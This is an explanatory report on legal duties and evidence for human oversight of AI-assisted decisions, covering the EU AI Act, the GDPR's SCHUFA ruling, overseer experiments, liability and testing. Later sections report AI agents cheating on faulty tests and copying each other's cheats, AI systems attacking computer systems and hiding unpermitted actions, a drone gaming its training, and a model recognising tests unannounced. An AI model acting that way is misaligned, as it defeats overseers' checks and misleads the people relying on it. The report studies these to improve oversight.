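Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 per cent of false matches will be accepted by both. If both make mistakes because they trust the same high similarity score, the figure could be close to 30 per cent, even though neither knew what the other had decided.

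The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under European or national law. The rule could therefore be absent where a false match is most likely to put someone in jail, as one did in St. Louis. Article 26 offers some protection by barring police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a match from a system that searches recorded material.

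### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, no one yet has to comply with either article. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
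|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the wording of the two articles, but it weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so the change mainly affects other staff.

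The exemption for older systems is a larger gap. If a provider first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, neither the provider nor the banks that use it will have to follow Articles 14 and 26 unless its design changes significantly. Even copies sold years later count as old if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Providers update AI systems often, so many systems may not stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives providers a reason to argue that their updates are minor.

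### A score that counts as the decision

Another European rule on human involvement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

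An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

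If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of the score to her, because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have explained it, because it did not know how the score was produced.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the score as having a "determining role" in such cases. According to JD Supra, the German court that referred the case accepted that lenders could in principle depart from the score, and that they sometimes refused people with good scores. But a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this made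 the score a decision. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications with low scores each month. A loan officer must approve every refusal, but her screen shows only the applicant's name, the amount and the score. She spends two minutes on each application and overrides four refusals. The bank tells applicants that a person made the decision, but a low score leads to refusal in 99.6 per cent of cases, so under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself very likely counts as the decision. The officer could hardly do better, because her screen would not show, for example, that a debt in the applicant's record belonged to someone else.

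Now suppose the officer also sees bank statements, spends 15 minutes on each file and can approve a loan without asking her manager. She overrides 80 refusals, but a low score still leads to refusal in 92 per cent of cases. The Court did not say whether that rate is low enough. A careful officer will usually agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement is good evidence of rubber-stamping only when the officer lacked the information, time or authority to disagree.

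Like *Reyes*, the polio vaccine case, the ruling means that a company cannot leave everything to a professional in the middle who does not really exercise judgement. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the ruling covers arrangements in which people took part but followed the score for almost all credit decisions.

The law firm DLA Piper thinks the AI Act and data protection law increasingly expect the same things of a human reviewer in practice. But the two laws create different incentives. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement, so a company has a reason to at least appear to involve a person. Under the AI Act, a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if a capable person reviews every score, so a company gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer.

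### Green's critique

Both laws are based on the assumption that a person with the right support can catch a machine's mistakes. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that most relied on abilities that people had not been shown to have. People tended to defer to algorithms when they should not, and override them in ways that made decisions less accurate or less fair.

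Green's second objection was that oversight policies make the problem worse, because they give officials a reason to adopt flawed systems and someone to blame when the systems fail. He proposed shifting the burden to government agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

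### Experiments on overseers

The evidence since then mostly supports Green's first point, with some exceptions that matter for how employers organise the work.

The closest test of the AI Act's assumptions is an experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

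Part of the explanation may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally likely to repay, and a system refuses 80 of the men and 120 of the women. Each of the 200 refusals could look plausible to the officer reviewing it, and the pattern appears only when someone adds them up. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of how a system performs over many cases. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create something like Elish's moral crumple zone.

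Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) found a similar weakness in recruitment. Their 528 participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI system that favoured some races over others. When the bias was severe, participants followed it up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made them 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

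Training reduces the problem less than Article 26 might suggest. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model on every case, and the other half received deliberately wrong advice on three of the six. The first group scored 85 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second scored 73 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 62 per cent on the other three. The trained doctors resisted much of the bad advice, but it still clearly lowered their accuracy.

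Experience also helps people resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with a suggestion that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified 20 per cent correctly and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

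*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites another study from 2023, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, so it does not show how often clinicians accepted bad advice. Suppose they made 44 errors, 20 of them from following the AI. They would have accepted half of the AI's mistakes if it had been wrong 40 times, but only a tenth if it had been wrong 200 times.

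In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making participants think before they received the AI's advice, for instance by deciding first, reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an employer that chooses an interface by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

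Other changes backfire. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions and required some of them to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong. Those people became more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing took less work. DLA Piper's advice to record and analyse overrides is otherwise sensible, but if staff must write a justification only when they disagree, they may disagree less. A bank could avoid this by also requiring a short reason for a random sample of agreements.

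Real overseers do the job for months, but none of these experiments lasted that long. If a system errs once in 200 files and an officer reviews 100 a day, she sees one error every two days on average, and her attention may lapse as a driver's can with Autopilot. But a real officer may also know her customers and worry about her job, while a participant in an online study has little at stake. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which designs help than about how many errors a particular bank's staff would miss.

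### How a regulator could tell

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. A regulator can confirm that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but neither fact shows that the person catches mistakes. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. This is the right measure, but it takes a long time to apply if serious errors are rare.

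A quicker test is for a bank to slip 50 files with known mistakes into an officer's ordinary work and count how many she catches. If she catches 20, her true detection rate is probably between about 28 and 54 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that she misses many errors, and testing several officers would be enough to compare one screen design with another. The test covers only mistakes the bank thought to plant, and someone has to remove the planted files before they affect a customer.

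### Penalties as proof of a human fallback

Bauer considers whether a company could use contracts to prove what a regulator cannot easily see. He imagines a company that sells expert work produced with AI and says its staff can step in when the AI fails. The client cannot tell from a good report whether those staff still have the skill to rescue a bad one. In the model, the company can demonstrate that skill by promising to pay a penalty if the work fails, because a company without the skill would find the promise too expensive.

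The penalty must be large enough to compensate the client even though some failures are impossible to prove:

smallest sufficient penalty = client's loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

If the client stands to lose €100,000 and could prove a failure 80 per cent of the time, the penalty must be at least €125,000. A checking tool that relies on the same AI model as the tool that produced the work may make the same mistake. If that lowers the chance of proof to 60 per cent, the minimum penalty rises to about €167,000. The company must have enough capital or insurance to pay it, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

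A court that allows only compensation would stop at €100,000, which is never enough unless proof is certain. English courts can go further. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, they enforce a payment above the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would accept a human fallback as such an interest only where the penalties people expect courts to enforce are large enough to prove that the fallback exists. What courts enforce then depends on what people expect, and the reverse. With his figures for England, the relationship is:

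average multiple of the loss that courts enforce = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the expected multiple is sufficient

If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough in about 46 per cent of his cases. The average is then 2.38 times the loss, so expectations rise until they reach four times the loss. If people expect 1.5 times the loss, that is enough in almost none of the cases, the average is just above one times the loss, and expectations fall until courts enforce only the loss itself. The dividing line between these two outcomes is an initial expectation of 1.77 times the loss.

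Bauer's main result is that a temporary shock can do permanent damage. In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which reduced what companies could credibly promise to pay. In one of his examples, an exclusion that lasts one period does no lasting harm, but one that lasts three or more periods pushes expectations below the line, and they stay there after the insurance returns. When he adds random changes in expectations, recovery becomes possible but can take an extremely long time.

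Bauer had software check the core of the mathematics, so that part of the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are weak. He knows of no court that has recognised a human fallback as a legitimate interest, and he calibrated the figures from legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from contracts. He also concedes that companies could largely escape the trap by drafting the payment as part of the main bargain instead of a penalty for breach. The model omits the people Article 14 is meant to protect, such as a refused loan applicant, who is not a party to the contract between a bank and its supplier. It also assumes that no regulator could observe human skill, although a regulator could partly do so by planting errors and checking whether people catch them. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy and publishes a book based on this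 research.

### Is the duty worth having?

The duty can be justified even if overseers miss many mistakes. If a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people a year and staff catch 40 per cent of those mistakes, 400 of those people get loans. The duty also makes companies pay for things that the experiments suggest are useful, such as experienced reviewers and better interfaces, and it requires the deployer to give reviewers authority. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, not as a substitute for a good system.

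Green would reply that a poor system gets approved because oversight is promised. If officials would have rejected the credit scorer without a human reviewer, the 600 wrongly refused applicants should be compared with the number the old procedure would have wrongly refused. Oversight could also make a good system worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

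Read literally, Article 14 bars providers from selling a high-risk system unless people can oversee it effectively, which answers the objection about systems that nobody can supervise. The difficulty is enforcement, because among the uses listed in the Act, an outside body must currently assess only biometric systems before sale. The provider of a credit scorer therefore judges for itself whether its design allows effective oversight. Given the experiments' findings, a provider's own judgement is poor evidence unless the provider has tested real reviewers on known errors.

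For some systems, reviewing every output is the wrong kind of oversight. The bank in the earlier example spends 33 hours a month giving each of 1,000 refusals a two-minute glance. If it had a valid exception under Article 22, it could automate the refusals openly and use the same 33 hours to give 100 applicants who object 20 minutes each. It would still need to check a sample of the refusals that no one objected to, because people who do not know their record is wrong are unlikely to object.

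## What makes reliance reasonable across the cases, and whether AI oversight can meet it

Six conditions recur across the cases on relying on opaque instruments, though no court has adopted a single test. Someone has validated the tool for the use in question and knows how often it errs. Someone keeps it in working order. A competent person uses it within its limits and follows up any red flags. The people it affects can challenge its output, and someone has to answer for the harm if it fails.

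The nine cases met these conditions to very different degrees:

| Case | Validated for this use | In working order | Within limits, by a competent person | Red flags followed up | Open to challenge | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath testers | Yes, on known solutions | Required, but a technician skipped a check | Certified operator | Third breath if readings disagree | Yes, through test records | Prosecution loses the reading |
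| Horizon | Presumed | Presumed | Not examined | Ignored | In theory, but the records stayed hidden | Sub-postmasters, wrongly |
| DNA software | Yes, less so for tiny traces | Laboratory validates its own set-up | Qualified expert | Left to cross-examination | Yes, including code in New Jersey | Party offering the result |
| Advisory medical software | Developer should disclose results | Rarely discussed | Clinician with time to review | Left to the clinician | Only by suing after harm | Doctor, sometimes the maker |
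| AI readings of scans | Trials for some uses | Rarely discussed | Radiologist, on similar patients | Disagreement calls for a second look | Only by suing after harm | Mainly the doctor |
| Autopilot | Meant for highways | No manufacturing fault shown | Neither | Repeated lockouts, no lasting restriction | Only by suing after harm | Driver 67%, maker 33% |
| AI-drafted filings | Not enough alone | Rarely discussed | Lawyer who reads the authorities | Lawyer must correct false citations | Yes, anyone can look up a case | Whoever signs |
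| Engineers, auditors and directors | Helps, but misses wrong inputs | Rarely discussed | Own work, or an expert's field | Required | Investors and clients can sue | Whoever signs, less for an expert's part |
| High-risk AI in Europe | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Deployer must monitor | Trained overseer with authority | Deployer must suspend a risky system | Limited, with no right to the logs | Provider and deployer |

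Breath testers come closest to meeting all six, and one technician who skipped a thermometer check still put thousands of convictions in doubt.

Some conditions can partly replace others. The harder an output is to check, the more its user depends on earlier testing. A lawyer does not need to know how often an AI system invents cases, because the lawyer can look up each case it cites. Nobody can retest a driver's breath months later, so the court has to rely on the breathalyzer's validation and calibration.

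The last condition determines who pays when careful reliance turns out badly, and gives that person a reason to maintain the other five conditions. It does not itself make reliance more careful.

### Who has to prove that the tool works

In New Jersey cases on breath testers and US federal cases on DNA software, the party relying on the tool had to show that it was reliable, but in the Horizon cases the accused had to show that the software was unreliable. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove it, although European courts will be able to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence.

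These differences do not depend on how serious the consequences are, since the English presumption applied even in criminal trials. Who holds the records is a better guide to who should bear the burden. The police hold the calibration reports, Fujitsu held the error log, and an insurer holds the logs of its claims software. A rule that presumes the tool was working protects a party that has those records and does not disclose them.

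Hiring an expert may not solve this problem. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) points out that an engineer from one company will not know how another company built and tested its model. The code is of little use without the data. If the person affected has to identify a fault before the other side must prove anything, the challenge will usually fail at that point.

### Who bears the risk that remains

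Some errors go undetected even when everyone takes care. Suppose a well-tested program misses a tumour that no competent doctor would have noticed. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient bears the loss. An English hospital may have to pay anyway, because its duty is non-delegable. Under the European directive, the maker pays if the patient can prove a defect. In America, premarket approval can leave the patient with no claim against anyone.

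Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the UK taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model may therefore have to pay an injured patient and have nobody to recover the money from. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce's final statement also discusses contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces what a careless claimant can recover.

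*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) would put more of the risk on makers. It proposes strict liability for now, partly because society does not yet depend on AI as it does on medicine or ordinary software. As AI becomes part of everyday life, courts would move to negligence, judging matters of discretion by professional custom and matters on which experts agree by ordinary reasonable care.

The choice between those two standards could decide a case. Rebecca Crootof's Jotwell review of the article uses OpenAI as an example. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury could find that the company foresaw how people would misuse ChatGPT and did too little about it. Under the professional standard, the company could answer that it does more than most of its competitors. *The T.J. Hooper* and *Bolam* differ in the same way, though in those cases the defendant was the tool's user.

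The cost of an error should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it. A lawyer can catch a false citation, so the lawyer should answer for it. If no user could have caught the error, only the maker or the organisation that chose the tool could have prevented it. Making the person who signed pay for it would create a moral crumple zone. Strict liability might discourage some useful tools, but as Crootof points out, if makers do not pay for the harm and nobody else compensates the victims, the public bears the cost.

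### Selbst's argument about errors nobody can foresee

Selbst argues that AI may leave negligence law unable to compensate many of the people it harms. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Negligence law makes someone liable only if greater care would have prevented the harm.
2. Some AI copies what people can do, such as recognising a bus, so a person watching can see its mistakes. AI that advises on decisions is often valuable because it finds patterns that people cannot see.
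3. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from such a system has no principled basis for rejecting it, and must believe it or not "almost as an article of faith". Often the injury is what reveals the mistake.
4. The real choice was whether to use the system at all. If that choice was reasonable, it cannot be unreasonable to miss an error that nobody could detect.
5. A court must then hold the user liable for every such error, which is strict liability, or for none. Courts will probably choose none.

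AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries while leaving more of the remaining victims without compensation.

The third step is the most open to dispute, and Selbst accepts that it does not always hold. In one study, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, probably because people with asthma got help sooner, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. The researchers had built the model so that people could read it, and a doctor would have known to overrule it. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctor would not have known what to think. Users can also learn where a system tends to fail, as hospital staff at Duke University began to do with a tool for detecting sepsis. But Selbst doubts that courts will learn as quickly, because companies keep their failures secret, AI changes fast,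 and its errors depend on where people use it.

Rick Wagner, a personal injury lawyer, focuses on the organisation rather than the individual user in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026). He argues that when an organisation selects a system, sets its parameters and builds it into daily work, it is responsible for the foreseeable results, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error.

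Wagner's main precedent is Colossus, a program that American insurers adopted in the late 1990s to value injury claims using fixed rules rather than learning from data. Insurers called it advisory, but lawsuits and investigations revealed that it often put strong pressure on what adjusters offered, and Allstate reached a settlement with regulators in several states. Wagner imagines a health insurer whose AI system flags suspicious claims. Its adjusters are busy, are judged on speed, and must justify in writing any departure from the system. A patient's treatment is delayed and the patient gets worse. The insurer foresaw, or should have foreseen, that adjusters in that position would exercise little judgement.

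That answers the fourth step fairly well. After buying the system, the insurer decides every day to keep using it, and each month of results gives it more evidence about whether it should. Colossus is weaker support than Wagner suggests, because disputes over insurers' claims practices and a settlement do not establish a rule of negligence.

Duties to choose and monitor well also leave the same causation problem that arose with the program that missed cancers in women with dense breasts. Suppose an insurer carelessly keeps a system that wrongly refuses 20 claims in every 1,000, when a better one would wrongly refuse only 12 of those 20 and make no other mistakes. The carelessness harmed 8 of the 20 claimants, but all 20 could lose in court because the chance that it harmed any particular one is only 40 per cent. Mishcon de Reya note that the final UK statement expands on "material contribution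 to damage", an approach that can help when several causes combined to produce one injury, but it is less obviously useful here because the carelessness either caused a particular refusal or did not.

A well-chosen system will still make some errors even if it is monitored perfectly. Selbst accepts that the law already leaves some accidents uncompensated, and thinks negligence law fails only if too many go uncompensated. He and Wagner therefore disagree mostly about how many AI errors a careful organisation could have prevented, and that number depends on how well organisations can meet the six conditions.

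### Testing a model that keeps changing

In *State v. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court found version 3.11 of the Alcotest software reliable and expressly declined to comment on other models. Drivers later challenged readings from machines that technicians had calibrated with a different brand of thermometer from the one mentioned in *Chun*, and the New Jersey Appellate Division considered whether those readings were admissible in *State v. Holland* (2011).

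By that standard, an error rate for one AI model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it. An organisation can insist on a fixed version and test any replacement on its own cases before switching. That becomes difficult if the supplier withdraws the old version before testing is finished.

Open-ended uses are harder to validate because an error rate has to be measured over a defined set of tasks. Suppose staff give an AI assistant 950 routine letters and 50 legal questions, and it gets 5 letters and 15 questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 2 per cent, but it is wrong on 30 per cent of the legal questions. If the staff come to trust it and ask 200 legal questions in every 1,000 tasks, the overall rate rises to 6.4 per cent even though the model has not changed. The organisation has to divide the work into stated uses and measure each one, or forbid the uses it has not measured.

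Limits on what a tool can do also make the kinds of harm it causes easier to predict. Selbst wrote in 2020 that these would stay predictable while AI remained a tool with one purpose, because a diagnostic program, for example, can misdiagnose but will not do something else entirely. Many current systems have more than one purpose. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An organisation that gives an AI system broad access to its computers cannot rely on a test of how often the system answers questions correctly.

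An AI model is easier to keep in working order in one respect, because it does not age like a fuel cell. But its behaviour also depends on the instructions, databases and records around it, which staff may change every week. The nearest equivalent of calibration is to test the system on a private set of cases with known answers, at regular intervals and after every change.

### Errors that raise no red flag

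The sagging Hartford roof was a visible sign of possible error, as is a disagreement between two Alcotest readings, but a fluent wrong answer from an AI may look exactly like a right one. People can reliably reject only output that is obviously absurd. Selbst describes an experimental drone that learned to fly out of its circle because its trainers would then put it back in the middle. A person at the controls would have ignored an instruction to leave the circle, but would have had no reason to ignore a plausible instruction.

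He sees two ways for the law to treat people who cannot sustain the attention a system requires. It can demand exceptional attention, so that fewer people use the system, or it can accept what an average person manages, which leaves more victims uncompensated. The experiments on overseers make the second option more realistic, but an organisation can also change what the reviewer sees. It can have someone compare a sample of the AI system's inputs with the original documents, or run a separate check and show the reviewer only the cases where the two results differ.

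Such warnings have to be fairly rare. Programs that warn doctors about drug interactions have often raised so many alarms that doctors ignored them or switched them off.

### When AI checks AI

A second AI system is an obvious way to create those warnings because it could read every output without getting tired. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents can see one another's work.

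The agents, all running the model gpt-5.6-luna, had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model's error rate when tested alone was therefore a very poor guide to how it would behave in a team.

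In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 copied it, although the record nearly always labelled it as rejected. This copying would matter a great deal with a weaker reviewer. If a reviewer missed one cheat in 20 and the share of cheats among 1,000 submissions rose from 4 to 34 per cent, the number getting through would rise from 2 to 17.

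Some countermeasures worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again. When a new agent took over with the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had seen no cheat. An organisation could reasonably respond by removing rejected work from any record that other agents read.

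Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so agents handling insurance claims might behave differently. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's, so an organisation would have to test its own agents together, on the work it uses them for.

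### How far anyone can look inside

Defendants in New Jersey eventually had experts read the Alcotest's source code. Reading an AI model is much harder, because its behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned values. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into parts people could understand and to explain how those parts work together. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that a Google DeepMind team had already made.

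Anthropic made its change partly because reading what a model writes may become a less effective check. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

A partial alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one AI model to describe that activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

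In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the technique found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although it had not said so. This matters for validation because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use. The best protection is to draw test cases from ordinary work, without marking them as tests.

A model's written reasoning may reveal less in future, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. But these monitors require access to the model's internals, which refused claimants and many deployers do not have. For now, the person affected would benefit more from the version number, the validation results for similar cases, the log of what the system received, and a chance to have someone rerun the decision with corrected facts.

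### A thousand claims a day

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision and catch 40 per cent of the errors. They correct 8 of the day's 20 errors, and the other 12 reach claimants.

The insurer sees only the 8 corrections, which could mean very different things:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors that pass |
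|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 72 |

If the reviewers grow tired and catch half as many errors, the corrections fall from 8 to 4 and the system appears to have improved.

Now suppose the insurer picks 300 decisions at random, and experts redo each one from the original documents without seeing the AI system's answer. The chance that they find no errors is:

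chance of no errors = (1 − error rate)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if the experts find nothing wrong, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this limit approximately, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

After review, 1.2 per cent of this insurer's decisions are still wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain three or four errors on average, with a less than 3 per cent chance of containing none. If the experts find four, the best estimate is that 1.3 per cent of decisions are wrong, with a likely range of 0.4 to 3.4 per cent. Since the reviewers correct another 0.8 per cent of decisions, the insurer can also estimate that reviewers catch about 38 per cent of errors, though the true figure could be from about 20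 to 70 per cent.

The two methods justify different things:

| | Reviewing every decision | Redoing 300 random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant whose claim the system wrongly refused | Has a 40% chance of a correction | Gets no help unless the claim is in the sample |
| An insurer deciding whether to keep the system | Learns little without knowing the catch rate | Gets an estimate of the error rate, or an upper limit |
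| A court judging the insurer's care | Sees that someone looked at this claim | Sees whether the insurer had grounds to use the system |
| A new model or a new mix of claims | Reviewers still catch some errors | The insurer has to repeat the test |

Even a sample with no errors is consistent with up to 10 errors a day, and it can miss a serious fault in a small group of claims. Suppose 5 of the day's 1,000 claims involve a rare illness and the system gets half of them wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 47 per cent chance of containing none of those errors. The insurer would have to sample claims for that illness separately, which it can do only if it suspects a problem there.

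Redoing decisions also requires a right answer to compare them with. Experts can usually establish whether a policy covers a claim, but nobody can know how the same patient would have fared on a different drug, as Selbst points out about personalised treatment. To check treatment advice, an organisation would have to compare results across groups of patients, which takes longer and reveals less about each decision.

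If a review takes three minutes and a full re-examination takes an hour, re-examining the sample of 300 takes as long as six days of ordinary review. An insurer whose supplier replaces the model every month would spend about 300 hours a month on testing, on top of roughly 1,000 hours of review. If it cannot staff both, it can keep the old version for longer, or it can take the testing hours from routine reviews, in which case more errors would reach claimants.
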